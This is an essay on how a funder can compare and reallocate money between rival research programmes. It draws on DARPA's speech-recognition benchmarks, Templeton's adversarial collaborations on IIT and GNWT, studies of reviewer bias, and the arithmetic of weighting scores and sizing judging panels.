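The funder also needs to know how large a lead must be to count as a real difference. In June 1990, Lincoln's best system got 427 of 480 sentences entirely right and BBN's got 426. NIST compared the sentences that only one of the two systems got right, 28 for Lincoln and 27 for BBN, and found no significant difference. A funder that always moved 10 units to the higher scorer would have moved a tenth of its budget because of one sentence. The choice of statistical test can also matter. For systems that worked for any speaker and used no grammar, NIST found no significant differences when it compared whole sentences, but CMU was significantly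 better when NIST compared word errors. The funder should therefore choose the test before it sees the scores.

### Knowledge-based and statistical methods

Speech researchers in the 1980s disagreed about whether to build expert knowledge of speech into their systems or let the systems learn from recordings. CMU took the knowledge-based approach in the work it presented in 1986. Its researchers studied pictures of speech sounds, sorted them into piles, identified the features that distinguished the sounds, and wrote programs to measure those features. They valued this method partly because they could look at the pictures to see why a program had made a mistake. The university's 1987 pronunciation dictionary relied on more than 150 rules.

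The rival approach used statistical models, especially hidden Markov models. These treat speech as the output of a series of hidden states, with probabilities for moving from one state to the next and for the sounds each state produces. A computer estimates the probabilities from recordings, so the method needs a lot of recorded speech but less phonetic theory. Jelinek's group at IBM had championed it since the 1970s.

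CMU had both a knowledge-engineering project and a statistical system, Sphinx, which also used human knowledge (Reddy 1989, *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*). CMU demonstrated Sphinx in 1987, and Reddy calls it the first system to recognise continuous speech accurately from a large vocabulary for any speaker. In April 1988 the group reported its results on 150 sentences drawn from the two 1987 tests. By June 1990, CMU, Lincoln Laboratory and the company SSI were all entering systems based on hidden Markov models, and CMU had the lowest error rate for unfamiliar speakers.

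The common task probably sped up this change, because researchers could see how well the statistical systems worked without first agreeing on a theory of speech. It also gave each group free training data, which helped the statistical camp more. But there were signs of this result before the tests began. Language Industry Monitor reports an industry analyst's view that the most successful system in ARPA's 1971 programme, built by two CMU students, had virtually no linguistic capabilities. Faster computers would have helped the statistical methods in any case.

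The measure was not neutral in origin either. According to Liberman, the practice of comparing algorithms by automatic score on fixed data came from Jelinek's group, so the statistical camp had worked this way for years before DARPA adopted it. A knowledge-based system could still be scored on the same terms, as ANGEL was.

### How far the scores decided who got money

DARPA does not appear to have allocated its funding by test score. At the 1986 workshop, Sears told the groups that the essence of the programme was cooperation. He wanted them to use whatever worked, no matter who had invented it, and not to duplicate one another's techniques. Language Industry Monitor later called the tests "cooperative competitions".

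The list of funded groups fits this description. Apart from the standards bureau, eight research organisations took part in the programme in March 1987. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* lists seven of them among the ten groups that received money for spoken language research in 1991. The exception was Schlumberger, an oil-services company with a research laboratory in Palo Alto. It did not take the early benchmark tests, so a poor score on them cannot explain its absence.

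CMU is the clearest case of a research programme declining while its researchers kept their funding. DARPA continued to fund the university as it switched its test entries from ANGEL to Sphinx, a statistical system. A funder that had cut CMU's money after ANGEL scored poorly might have lost Sphinx as well. This is a reason to let groups change their approach before cutting their funding, at least if they can work on more than one.

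The machine translation programme that ARPA began in the early 1990s looks more like the example of A and B. The agency funded IBM, Dragon Systems and a joint team from three American universities to build separate systems for translating financial texts, and it planned to test them all. IBM's statistical approach was still unproven, but three years of funding gave the teams some protection from a single bad result.

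The scores had more influence on the size of the whole budget. Liberman says DARPA first adopted the common task mainly to convince sceptics that its new programme would avoid the "glamour and deceit" that Pierce had condemned. Later, regular evidence of small improvements helped the agency justify funding for decades, even before it had a successful product.

### Why the method lasted

Liberman also argues that the common task made it easier for new groups to join, since they did not have to invent a problem or collect data. Many joined without DARPA's money. AT&T took part voluntarily, and by late 1993 there were volunteers from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to *Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*. A funder can therefore use a common task to learn about programmes it does not support, which is useful if it suspects that its original list of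 programmes was too short.

Researchers did not welcome the tests at first, and some said they felt as if they were back in kindergarten. But those who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because they could change one part of a system and immediately see whether it helped. Since the groups used the same data and scoring method, they could also tell whether another group's idea was worth copying.

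Measurement was only part of the explanation. Wayne found out what everyone thought before a decision, and he was good at finding government agencies that needed the research. He and Liberman later wrote a history of the field. A summary in the magazine of AAAI, the main American association for artificial intelligence, credits ambitious numerical goals and strong multiyear funding as well as the common task. It also mentions larger datasets and faster computers. A funder that copied the tests but paid for only one year at a time would miss part of DARPA's method.

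### What the common task cost

One drawback was pressure to produce quick results. An audience member at ARPA's 1992 workshop warned that frequent evaluations might encourage researchers to "hug the shore" instead of trying risky, long-term work. Other critics told Language Industry Monitor that the yearly tests left too little time for real development. Remko Scha, a professor in Amsterdam who had worked at BBN, praised ARPA for making researchers prove their claims but suggested leaving the groups alone for about five years.

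Liberman points out that decades of small improvements made speech recognition and machine translation usable without any major breakthrough. But a group that only makes changes that improve its next score will never try a change that makes the system worse for two years and much better afterwards.

The groups also did a lot of work that was of little use elsewhere. In the third Message Understanding Conference, a test in which systems extracted information from news reports about terrorism, participants needed an average of one person-year to adapt their systems to the test. Madeleine Bates of BBN similarly said that much of the effort behind the best systems for a flight-booking task would not carry over to a new application.

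The tests also largely left out some subjects. Language Industry Monitor complained that researchers understood too little about how people use language in conversation, and that work on this did not fit into one-year blocks. Decades later, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) observed in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that some systems with impressive benchmark results still performed poorly when people used them for different purposes.

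The convergence on statistical methods is harder to judge. It was a success if those methods were better. But once every group has adopted the leading approach, the funder is no longer supporting an alternative in case that approach reaches a limit, and the test cannot measure what the abandoned approach might have achieved with another ten years of work.

### Two checks before adopting a measure

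Before adopting a measure, the funder should find out whether each camp would accept it without knowing the results. The easiest way is to show both camps invented scores, with A ahead in some and B ahead in others, and ask what they would conclude. If B's camp says that even a large lead for A would mean nothing, the funder should find out why before running the test.

The word error rate would probably have passed this check with CMU's knowledge-based researchers, who already tested their programs on new recordings and counted the mistakes. Even strong opponents of statistics could have accepted it, since they could object to counting words inside a system and still agree that a speech recogniser should get the words right. Liberman recalls that in the late 1970s Kenneth Church, later a leading advocate of statistical methods, was still quoting one of his artificial intelligence professors: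 "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Researchers studying conversation would have had a stronger reason to reject the measure, because the naval test used single sentences read aloud.

The funder should also ask whether a programme with the right approach but slow progress would score above zero. The answer often depends on whether the measure gives credit for partial success. Suppose a young speech recognition programme improves from 30 to 60 percent of words correct. If a sentence has eight words and errors are independent, the share of sentences it gets entirely right rises only from 0.007 percent to 1.7 percent. On a test of 100 sentences, it would probably score zero the first time and one or two the second. A funder that counted only correct sentences might have cut the programme's budget by then, even though its share of correct words had doubled.

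If B would score zero on every shared measure for the next ten years, the funder shouldn't compare it with A on those measures yet. It can ask B's researchers to name an intermediate result that would count as progress, such as recognising individual speech sounds before whole words, and judge B by that until the funder can use the same test for both programmes.

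## What to do when the camps dispute the measure

Suppose the funder shows both camps the invented scores, and B's camp replies that even a large lead for A would mean nothing. B's researchers may be protecting their income, but they may also have a serious objection. If the funder overrules a serious objection, it could end up paying for whichever programme happens to suit the measure.

### Why the camps disagree

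Thomas Kuhn argued in his 1973 lecture "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" that scientists in rival camps share most of their standards. They all want theories that are accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple, and likely to suggest new research. But these standards are vague and can conflict. Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's older system until Kepler revised it decades later, and it contradicted the physics of the time. But it explained more simply why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Astronomers could reasonably disagree about which system to prefer, depending on whether they cared more about that kind of simplicity or about consistency with physics.

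Kuhn did not think any rule could determine how much weight the two astronomers should give each standard. A funder that combines several measures into one score still has to choose the weights.

Camps can also disagree about which problem they are trying to solve, as with two leading theories of consciousness. According to *Illuminating consciousness*, integrated information theory (IIT) is largely an attempt to explain why any physical system has experiences at all. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) is mainly about how information in the brain becomes available for a person to report. If a funder scored both theories on how well they predict what people report, IIT's camp could fairly object that the measure tests progress on GNWT's problem rather than its own.

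In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) point out that support for a theory of consciousness often depends heavily on the methods researchers choose, and they suspect confirmation bias. Each camp may therefore have many successes on its own instruments and few on its rival's.

### The Templeton collaborations

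In an adversarial collaboration, rival camps design a study together and fix their predictions in advance. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the method, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation turned it into a way of giving grants. *Want To Accelerate Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Potgieter, 2020) sets out the foundation's reasons. Neuroscientists and their funders faced a dozen or so mostly incompatible theories of consciousness and could not afford to explore them all. If experiments could eliminate half of them, funders would have more money to test each of the others.

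The foundation committed $30 million to the initiative. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Adversarial Collaboration Drives Breakthroughs in Understanding Human Consciousness* reports that the foundation earmarked two-thirds of this for up to five large projects. It started with $5 million for a comparison of IIT and GNWT. To get the money, leading proponents of both theories had to agree on an experiment and on the rules for deciding whether it had falsified either theory.

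Templeton World Charity Foundation brought the camps together in a workshop before funding a project. *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects* lists six sets of meetings, five of which led to a funded study. The exception was a 2020 workshop on IIT and orchestrated objective reduction, a theory that links consciousness to quantum processes in the brain. The participants could not find a suitable experiment. Funders can expect this to happen sometimes, and finding out at a workshop is much cheaper than finding out after several years of research.

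### What the Cogitate study tested

Cogitate, the study of IIT and GNWT, began with a meeting in Seattle in March 2018. According to IIT, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its proponents think the relevant network is probably at the back of the brain. According to GNWT, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, in a sudden burst of activity called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a central role in this theory.

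Nobody can currently calculate phi for a human brain, and GNWT's computational core is also difficult to test directly. The collaborators therefore tested each camp's claims about where and when conscious activity occurs. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists can respond to unfavourable results by revising their claims about the brain and keeping the core, a strategy Lakatos described in research programmes generally.

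The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image faced left, right or forwards, and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants pressed a button when they saw one of two targets, such as a particular face or object. This let the researchers separate brain activity related to the task from activity related to seeing an image.

The researchers used three recording methods because each has a different weakness. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), used with 120 participants, tracks blood flow and locates activity well but responds slowly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used with 102, measures the brain's magnetic fields and times activity precisely but locates it less precisely. The other 34 participants were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes both time and locate activity precisely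 but cover only parts of the brain.

Two or three laboratories collected data with each method, and the plan kept proponents of the theories away from data collection and analysis. However, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* lists Melanie Boly as both a proponent of IIT and the principal investigator at the Wisconsin site, although other people collected the data there. For fMRI and MEG, the researchers refined their analyses on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

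### Which predictions passed

| Question | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person is seeing? | Best at the back of the brain, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal signals. Passed, but not a critical test of IIT. | In the prefrontal cortex. Passed for the type of image, but mostly failed for its orientation. |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is visible. Passed, except for orientation. | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears. The second burst was missing. |
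| Which areas are active in step? | Areas at the back of the brain, for as long as the image is visible. Failed. | The prefrontal cortex and image-selective areas, briefly. Failed on the agreed measure, but had some support on an exploratory one. |

To answer the question of where, the researchers trained computer programs to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Using data from the implanted electrodes, the programs were more than 95 percent accurate at the back of the brain and about 70 percent accurate in the prefrontal cortex. Activity at the back of the brain also let them tell which way a face was pointing. In the prefrontal cortex, only MEG picked up any sign of this, and the signal may have leaked from elsewhere.

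IIT's camp did not regard this as a critical test, because IIT is about the information a network has for itself, not an outside observer's ability to extract it. GNWT's camp had much more at stake.

In the test of duration, 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active as long as the image was visible. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pattern GNWT predicted, although 123 of them responded when an image appeared. Insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain this failure, because the same analysis found responses to both appearance and disappearance in visual areas. IIT did better, but its result was mixed, because activity related to a face's orientation faded after half a second, while the face was still on the screen.

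The connectivity test shows how much a result can depend on how it is measured. The preregistered measure compared the timing of brain waves in different areas, and it supported neither theory. The researchers then tried a measure based on changes in signal strength. With the implanted electrodes, this revealed the brief link to the prefrontal cortex that GNWT predicted but not the sustained link that IIT predicted. However, only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for IIT, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. If funding had depended on this result, the camps could have disputed both the change of measure and the placement of the electrodes.

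Even the pass mark is open to some dispute. Ferrante and colleagues write that a theory would pass the decoding test only if they could decode both the type of image and its orientation. But in their discussion, they call their approach lenient and write that evidence for either was enough to rule out failure. GNWT does well on the lenient version and badly on the strict one.

### How each camp read the results

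After the team presented its first results in June 2023, three judges concluded that IIT had done slightly better. The 2025 paper gives no verdict and leaves readers to weigh the evidence. Scientific American called the outcome effectively a draw.

IIT's proponents argued that the results supported their overall claim, since the back of the brain seemed sufficient for consciousness without the prefrontal cortex. They accepted that the results did not support their prediction about connectivity. The neutral researchers took that failure more seriously, calling it the most direct challenge to IIT because, according to the theory, a network's connections help determine what a person experiences.

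GNWT's proponents also published their own reading of the data, and the theory's predictions have since shifted. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a second comparison of the two theories, in macaques and mice. Lionel Naccache, who helped develop GNWT, is a co-author. In the protocol, a burst of activity when an image disappears is "not a direct prediction" of GNWT, because it should happen only if the person or animal is aware of the disappearance. The brain should also keep information active while the experience lasts. In Cogitate, GNWT's camp had predicted that the information would be stored silently between a burst when the image appeared and another when it disappeared.

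It is unclear how much the Cogitate results caused these changes. On Lakatos's view, revising the predictions is legitimate if the new version leads to a successful prediction of its own, and the animal experiments could provide one. But a funder that had cut GNWT's budget because of the missing burst would now be told that the theory had never really required it.

The dispute became much more public in September 2023, when more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the press had presented IIT as a leading, well-tested theory when the experiments had not tested its core claims. The philosopher David Chalmers, who had helped to develop Cogitate's predictions, replied that IIT had many problems but that the charge of pseudoscience was out of proportion. In 2025, critics of IIT restated their case in *Nature Neuroscience*.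 Giulio Tononi, who originated the theory, and his colleagues answered that the two sides were working in different paradigms, an answer close to Kuhn's diagnosis.

The letter's point about core claims has some merit, but it applies to GNWT as well. Calling a theory pseudoscience, unlike saying that it failed a test, implies that it should not have been in the comparison at all, and scores from the comparison can't resolve that objection.

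Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* recounts that Kahneman, who advised the Cogitate team early on, warned them not to expect the results to change anyone's mind, even if they clearly favoured one theory. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports that he still thought such studies worthwhile because other people in the field might change their minds. A funder has to decide what to pay for next, and it can do so even if the losing camp doesn't concede.

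### What happened next, and whether money moved

The later collaborations have mostly published plans. Gibbons and colleagues' protocol of February 2026 contains a detailed table of what would count as a pass for each theory, but no results. Their experiments will test more directly than Cogitate whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary, because they will interfere with activity there and see whether other areas still carry information about what the animal sees or hears.

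Another project, INTREPID, compares IIT with two theories in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. Proponents of the rival theories wrote a joint review, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), and have published protocols for individual experiments. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) reported that data collection was under way for one of them. That experiment uses an illusion in which a stationary target seems to vanish against a moving background. Participants either look towards the missing target or keep their eyes still while the experimenters move the image to reproduce the same view. If people need to sample the world actively to become conscious of something new, the target should reappear sooner when they move their eyes.

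ETHOS compares several theories in which consciousness depends on the brain representing its own states. It only began in the summer of 2024 and does not appear to have reported results.

The foundation's accounts of the series contain no evidence that anyone moved money between IIT and GNWT because of the results. Doing so within the series would have been difficult, because the foundation funded four of the five projects between May 2019 and December 2021, before Cogitate had any results to present. It funded the fifth, ETHOS, in December 2023, but that project's workshops took place in 2021, and the project compares neither IIT nor GNWT with a rival.

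The foundation has also funded a study of how the collaborations worked and affected the field, which may eventually show whether researchers or other funders changed what they study or fund. For now, the series is good evidence that a funder can pay rival camps to agree on a test, but not that the funder can use the results to decide where to put its money.

### When the weights decide the winner

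Ferrante and colleagues weighted their predictions before seeing the results, by how central each prediction was to its theory and how well each method could test it. They still concluded that researchers urgently need a formal way to combine evidence from different predictions and methods.

Suppose the funder scores A and B out of 100 for accuracy and for scope, two of the standards on Kuhn's list. A gets 80 for accuracy and 40 for scope, and B gets 50 and 75. If accuracy has a weight of w and scope has the rest, the totals are:

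A = 80w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 40w

B = 50w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 25w

A is ahead when 65w > 35, so accuracy must carry more than about 54 percent of the weight. With equal weights, B wins by 62.5 to 60. If accuracy counts for 60 percent, A wins by 64 to 60. Both weightings sound reasonable, and few people could say why one is right and the other wrong.

Now suppose the funder starts with 63 units for A and 37 for B and moves 10 units to the higher scorer. With equal weights, the split becomes 53 to 47. With 60 percent of the weight on accuracy, it becomes 73 to 27. The choice of weights changes A's budget by 20 units, yet someone may have made that choice in a few minutes, and a panel drawn from one camp would probably choose weights that favour that camp.

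The choice of scale can also change the ranking. If accuracy carries 55 percent of the weight, A is narrowly ahead, by 62 to 61.25. Suppose the funder instead gives the best programme on each measure 100 points and scores the other in proportion. A's scores become 100 and 53.3, B's become 62.5 and 100, and B is ahead by 79.4 to 79, although the weights and the underlying results are the same. The funder should fix both the weights and the scale before it sees any scores, but this only prevents manipulation and doesn't make the choice correct.

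### Paying for an agreed test

The best way to resolve the dispute is to find a result that the camps predict differently and that both accept as relevant. Working to agree on one can be useful in itself. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *COGITATE* (2025) quotes Liad Mudrik, a project leader, as saying that the team had made theoretical progress before it collected any data, because the theorists had to specify their predictions.

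An agreed test is expensive, but it can be worth funding even if it will probably be inconclusive. In the main example, dividing 100 units between A and B gives a 0.83 chance of solving the problem. Suppose a test costs 10 units. If it correctly shows which programme is right, the funder can spend the remaining 90 on that programme and succeed with probability 0.95. If the test is inconclusive, the funder divides the 90 units as before and the chance falls to 0.80. The test is worth funding if it has more than about a one-in-five chance of showing which programme is right, assuming that exactly one is right and the test never picks the wrong one.

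The calculation leaves out delay. Cogitate's first results came four years after the foundation funded it, and the full paper came almost two years after that. A funder with three-year review rounds would have had to make at least one decision before the first results.

INTREPID's researchers have a promising way to handle experiments that suit some theories better than others. Each theory's proponents predict the result of every experiment and state their confidence. A theory loses more when a confident prediction fails. Robinson and colleagues also advise against judging any theory until all the experiments are complete.

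As a simplified example, suppose A's camp gives a certain result a 90 percent chance and B's camp gives it 50 percent. If the result occurs, the evidence favours A by 1.8 to 1, and a funder that was 70 percent confident in A should become 81 percent confident. If it doesn't occur, the evidence favours B by 5 to 1, and the funder's confidence in A should fall to 32 percent. The funder does not have to decide how important the prediction was, because the camps have already done so by stating their confidence. The weakness of this method is that a cautious camp can avoid committing itself. If A's camp had said 55 percent, the funder would learn almost nothing from either outcome.

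Whatever test it uses, the funder should write down in advance how much money it will move after each possible result, including a draw. The Templeton foundation got the camps to agree on what would count against each theory, but it does not seem to have said how much funding either would lose.

### Judging each camp by its own measure

If the camps cannot agree on a test, the funder can keep the split between them fixed and use a separate measure within each. A's 63 units would go to the laboratories that do best by A's standards, and B's 37 to those that do best by B's. This suits programmes working on different parts of a problem, or pairs like IIT and orchestrated objective reduction, whose proponents could not find a shared experiment.

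Both camps then have a reason to improve, and neither has to accept the other's idea of success. But the funder learns nothing about whether 63 to 37 is the right split, so if its initial credences were wrong, the mistake will last as long as the arrangement does. Each camp could also choose an easy measure, though this matters less than in a direct comparison, because doing so would not win it money from its rival.

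This arrangement should have an end date. A funder might keep the split for two or three rounds and then bring the camps together again, because their programmes may make competing predictions by then.

### Moving money only when several weightings agree

The funder can also score the programmes under each camp's preferred weights and check whether the winner changes. Suppose A's camp wants accuracy to count for 70 percent and B's camp wants 30 percent. On the scores above, A wins by 68 to 57.5 under its camp's weights, and B wins by 67.5 to 52 under its own camp's. Because the winner depends on the weights, the funder leaves the funding shares unchanged.

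In the next round, A scores 80 for accuracy and 60 for scope, while B scores 50 and 65. A now wins by 74 to 54.5 with its own camp's weights and by 66 to 60.5 with B's. The funder can move money to A, and B's camp will find it hard to complain, even though B is still ahead on scope. The funder does not need to check the weightings in between, because A's lead changes by the same amount for every point of weight and A is ahead at both ends of the range.

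The funder must limit the range of weights. If B's camp could put all the weight on scope, it could block any transfer to A until A was ahead on scope as well. The rule also protects the existing split, which favours A's camp if it started with more money. It works best when the funder is fairly happy with the initial split and wants strong evidence before changing it.

### Leaving the shares alone

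Sometimes the funder should not reallocate. If the weights are so arbitrary that the total score is no evidence of which programme is right, moving 10 units in either direction from the 63–37 split lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point. That loss is small, but the calculation leaves out the harm done by breaking up a research team.

The larger danger is repetition, because a funder that has chosen the wrong weights will probably use them again, and they will tend to favour the same programme each time. After three transfers to A, the split would be 93 to 7. If the scores were still uninformative, the chance of success would then be about 0.73, more than nine percentage points lower than at the original split.

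Doing nothing also lowers the chance of success, by an amount that depends on which programme is right. If A is right, its 63 units give it an 88 percent chance of success, compared with 96 percent if it had the whole budget. If B is right, its 37 units give it only a 71 percent chance. The funder therefore has more to gain from a test that could show B is right than from another that only confirms A's lead, and it should look for such a test while keeping the shares unchanged.

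## Choosing judges when the experts belong to the camps

Even when both camps accept a measure, someone has to apply it. Software can count the wrong words in a transcript, but most measures of research need a person to decide whether a result is new, sound or important. The people best able to judge programme A usually work in A or have spent years arguing against it. The funder can look for judges outside both camps, but outsiders may be unable to tell a real advance from a well-written restatement of old work.

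Favouritism is the most obvious danger. Suppose every judge adds 10 points to their own programme's score. On a panel with eight judges from A and two from B, A gains 8 points on average and B gains 2, so A's lead is 6 points too large. That would be enough to change the winner in the earlier example, where A won by 64 to 60. A panel with equal numbers from each camp cancels the bias only if the camps are equally partial.

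Fair judges can also share a blind spot. If nobody in A's camp has learned to check a certain kind of experiment, ten judges from that camp will all miss the same flaw, whether it is in A's work or B's.

A different problem arises when one panel scores every programme, because its mistakes affect all of them in the same round. The advantage of a single panel is that marking everyone 10 points too low leaves the ranking intact, while two separate panels, one strict and one lenient, might reverse it. But suppose the funder supports five programmes that all depend on slow theoretical work, and any panel has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly dismissing such work. With a single panel, the chance that all five lose their funding together is one in ten. Five independent panels would make just as many mistakes on average, but the chance of losing all five programmes at once would be one in 100,000.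 AI safety research is particularly exposed to this risk because it has few grantmakers and increasingly uses AI models as graders.

### Favouritism and knowledge at the NIH

Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013) tried to measure how much expert reviewers favour their own area and how much their knowledge is worth. It linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the NIH committees that reviewed them. A committee typically has 15 to 30 permanent members, who serve for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones, and considers 40 to 80 applications at a meeting. A few members assess each application first. The committee then drops the weakest third to half without discussion, and everyone votes on the rest. The NIH funds applications almost entirely in order of their average score.

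Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of related reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent. She held the total equal because better scientists tend to be cited more, so applicants with related reviewers may be better scientists than those without. Permanent and temporary reviewers have similar scientific records, but permanent ones have more influence. If applicants with more permanent related reviewers did better, the reviewers' influence was the likely reason.

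Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists often apply for these large grants when the research is nearly finished, and publish it even if the NIH turns them down. She matched the titles of applications to articles by the same applicants, kept only the articles that appeared too soon for the grant to have affected them, and used their citations as a measure of quality.

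Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also better at recognising good work when they had related members. Li estimated that treating these applicants as unrelated would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research by 2 to 3 percent.

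Those figures come from a draft. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at about 3 percent. A funder could reasonably accept that loss to get two hostile camps to trust the result.

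The estimate may also overstate how well the experts judge. Li measured quality by citations, many of which come from the reviewers' own community. A dominant camp could fund its own work and then cite it heavily, which would make its judgement look good.

Li's theoretical model suggests that a camp can harm itself by being too partial. In the model, a reviewer knows more than the committee about work in his own area but also wants it funded. His recommendation is still worth following if he is only slightly biased. But if he is so biased that he would recommend almost anything, the committee learns nothing from him and rejects everything in his area, because it funds applications only when it has a good reason to.

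### When closer reviewers are harsher

In a randomised experiment, reviewers gave lower scores, not higher ones, to proposals closer to their own research. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned proposals to reviewers in a US medical school's competition for early-stage ideas about endocrine-related disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 proposals without knowing who had written them. The experimenters measured closeness by comparing each proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's publications.

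Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower, out of ten, than the most distant reviewers did. If only the closest experts had done the scoring, the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking. The researchers think experts see more of a proposal's faults. If distant reviewers had merely been less accurate, their scores would have been more scattered but not higher.

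Reviewers also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, adds that this did not depend on how close the reviewer was to the subject. Nobody can vary a proposal's novelty without changing the proposal, so the most novel proposals may have scored lower because they were worse. If they were not worse, a funder would have trouble protecting an unusual young programme just by choosing different experts.

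The results from the NIH and the medical school may differ because NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were. They may also differ because Li looked at whose work a reviewer had cited, while Boudreau and colleagues looked at shared topics. Neither measure is the same as belonging to a camp, because a reviewer may cite a paper to attack it, and two people who study the same disease may disagree about its cause.

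In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) examined 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal resembled the reviewer's publications, and counted the closest quarter of matches as expert reviews. Experts were too generous, giving slightly better scores than other reviewers, but only the experts' scores predicted how well the funded projects would do. When an expert placed a proposal lower by a fifth of the ranking, the project went on to get 63 percent fewer citations.

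But the worst scores the experts gave were generally accurate, while their best scores often went to projects that did poorly. If this applies to camps, the funder should pay close attention when A's researchers criticise work in A, and be more sceptical when they praise it. It should also be careful about replacing them with famous outsiders. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on the foundation's decisions, but their scores did not predict results any better.

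Experts may have looked more accurate partly because the foundation sent them mainstream proposals that were easier to judge. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) describes a registered trial that addresses this problem by randomly assigning each reviewer a proposal close to or far from their expertise. The trial compares the reviewer's predictions with what the project achieved. Franzoni planned to collect at least 490 reviews by early 2026.

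### Schools of thought

The favouritism that should worry a funder of rival programmes is "cognitive cronyism", in which reviewers help people who share their view of the subject. Boudreau and colleagues take the term from the sociologists Travis and Collins, who observed grant committees at Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council and argued in 1991 that critics of peer review paid too much attention to old-boy networks. Cognitive cronyism can change the direction of a whole field, whereas a reviewer who helps a friend may change only who gets the grant, because the friend may do much the same research as the person who lost it.

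Mahoney (1977) tested this more directly than the NIH study did. He sent journal reviewers manuscripts with the same experimental procedure but different results, and found a strong bias against results that contradicted the reviewer's theoretical perspective. The reviewers also agreed poorly with one another. Boudreau lists the experiment among studies that isolate causes poorly, so it is better evidence that the bias exists than of its size.

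British economics comes close to a case study, though nobody has run such an experiment on an entire national funding system. From 1986, the UK periodically assessed its universities' research, in what became the Research Assessment Exercise and later the Research Excellence Framework. Panels of academics graded each department's work, and the grades helped determine its core research funding. Most members of the economics panel were mainstream economists. Heterodox economists, who include Marxists, post-Keynesians and institutionalists, reject some basic assumptions of mainstream models, such as the assumption that people and firms make the best choice available to them.

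Frederic Lee, a heterodox economist who taught in Britain in the 1990s, and various co-authors argued that the assessments were driving heterodox economists out of economics departments. On their account, heads of department expected the panel to judge papers by the journals they appeared in, and the circulating lists of leading journals were almost entirely mainstream. Departments therefore hired people who published in those journals. When heterodox economists retired, mainstream economists tended to replace them, and other heterodox economists moved to business schools or other social science departments. Heterodox journals became less attractive to young researchers, who needed publications that would count towards the next assessment. Some universities stopped entering economics as a separate subject.

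Heterodox economists could have become rare in economics departments even if the panel had read every paper and graded it fairly. Heads of department only had to believe that the panel preferred certain journals, and hire accordingly. The grades moved money between universities, but the universities' hiring decisions changed the balance between the camps. The decline also left fewer heterodox economists to sit on the next panel.

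Heterodox economists in Italy have made a similar complaint about their country's national assessment. The economics panel openly used a ranking of journals, so departments could see what it would reward. Marcella Corsi, Carlo D'Ippoliti and others have argued that using the ranking puts heterodox work and the history of economic thought at a disadvantage.

A mainstream economist could reply that heterodox work got lower grades because it was weaker, or that the camp was already shrinking. The second reply has some force, because heterodox economics is also marginal in leading departments in the United States, which has no comparable national assessment. The first is much harder to settle. Mainstream journals rank higher partly because they receive more citations, but mainstream economists write most of the citing papers. A low ranking is therefore to be expected whether heterodox work is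 poor or the larger camp simply ignores it.

Lee's account plausibly explains how an assessment could squeeze out a camp, but it cannot show how much of the decline the assessments caused. To find out, the British authorities would have needed heterodox and mainstream judges to grade the same papers from the start, and would have had to keep the two sets of grades separate. A funder of A and B can do this at little cost.

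### Why ten judges may count as two

A funder that distrusts a small panel may be tempted to enlarge it, but this helps only if the new judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's score is the programme's true merit plus an error, and the errors are zero on average and equally large for every judge. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If the variance of one judge's error is σ², the variance of the average of k judges is:

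σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With independent judges, ρ is 0 and this becomes σ²/k. The extra term appears because each judge's error tends to move with those of the other k − 1. The panel is therefore as accurate as a smaller number of independent judges:

Effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

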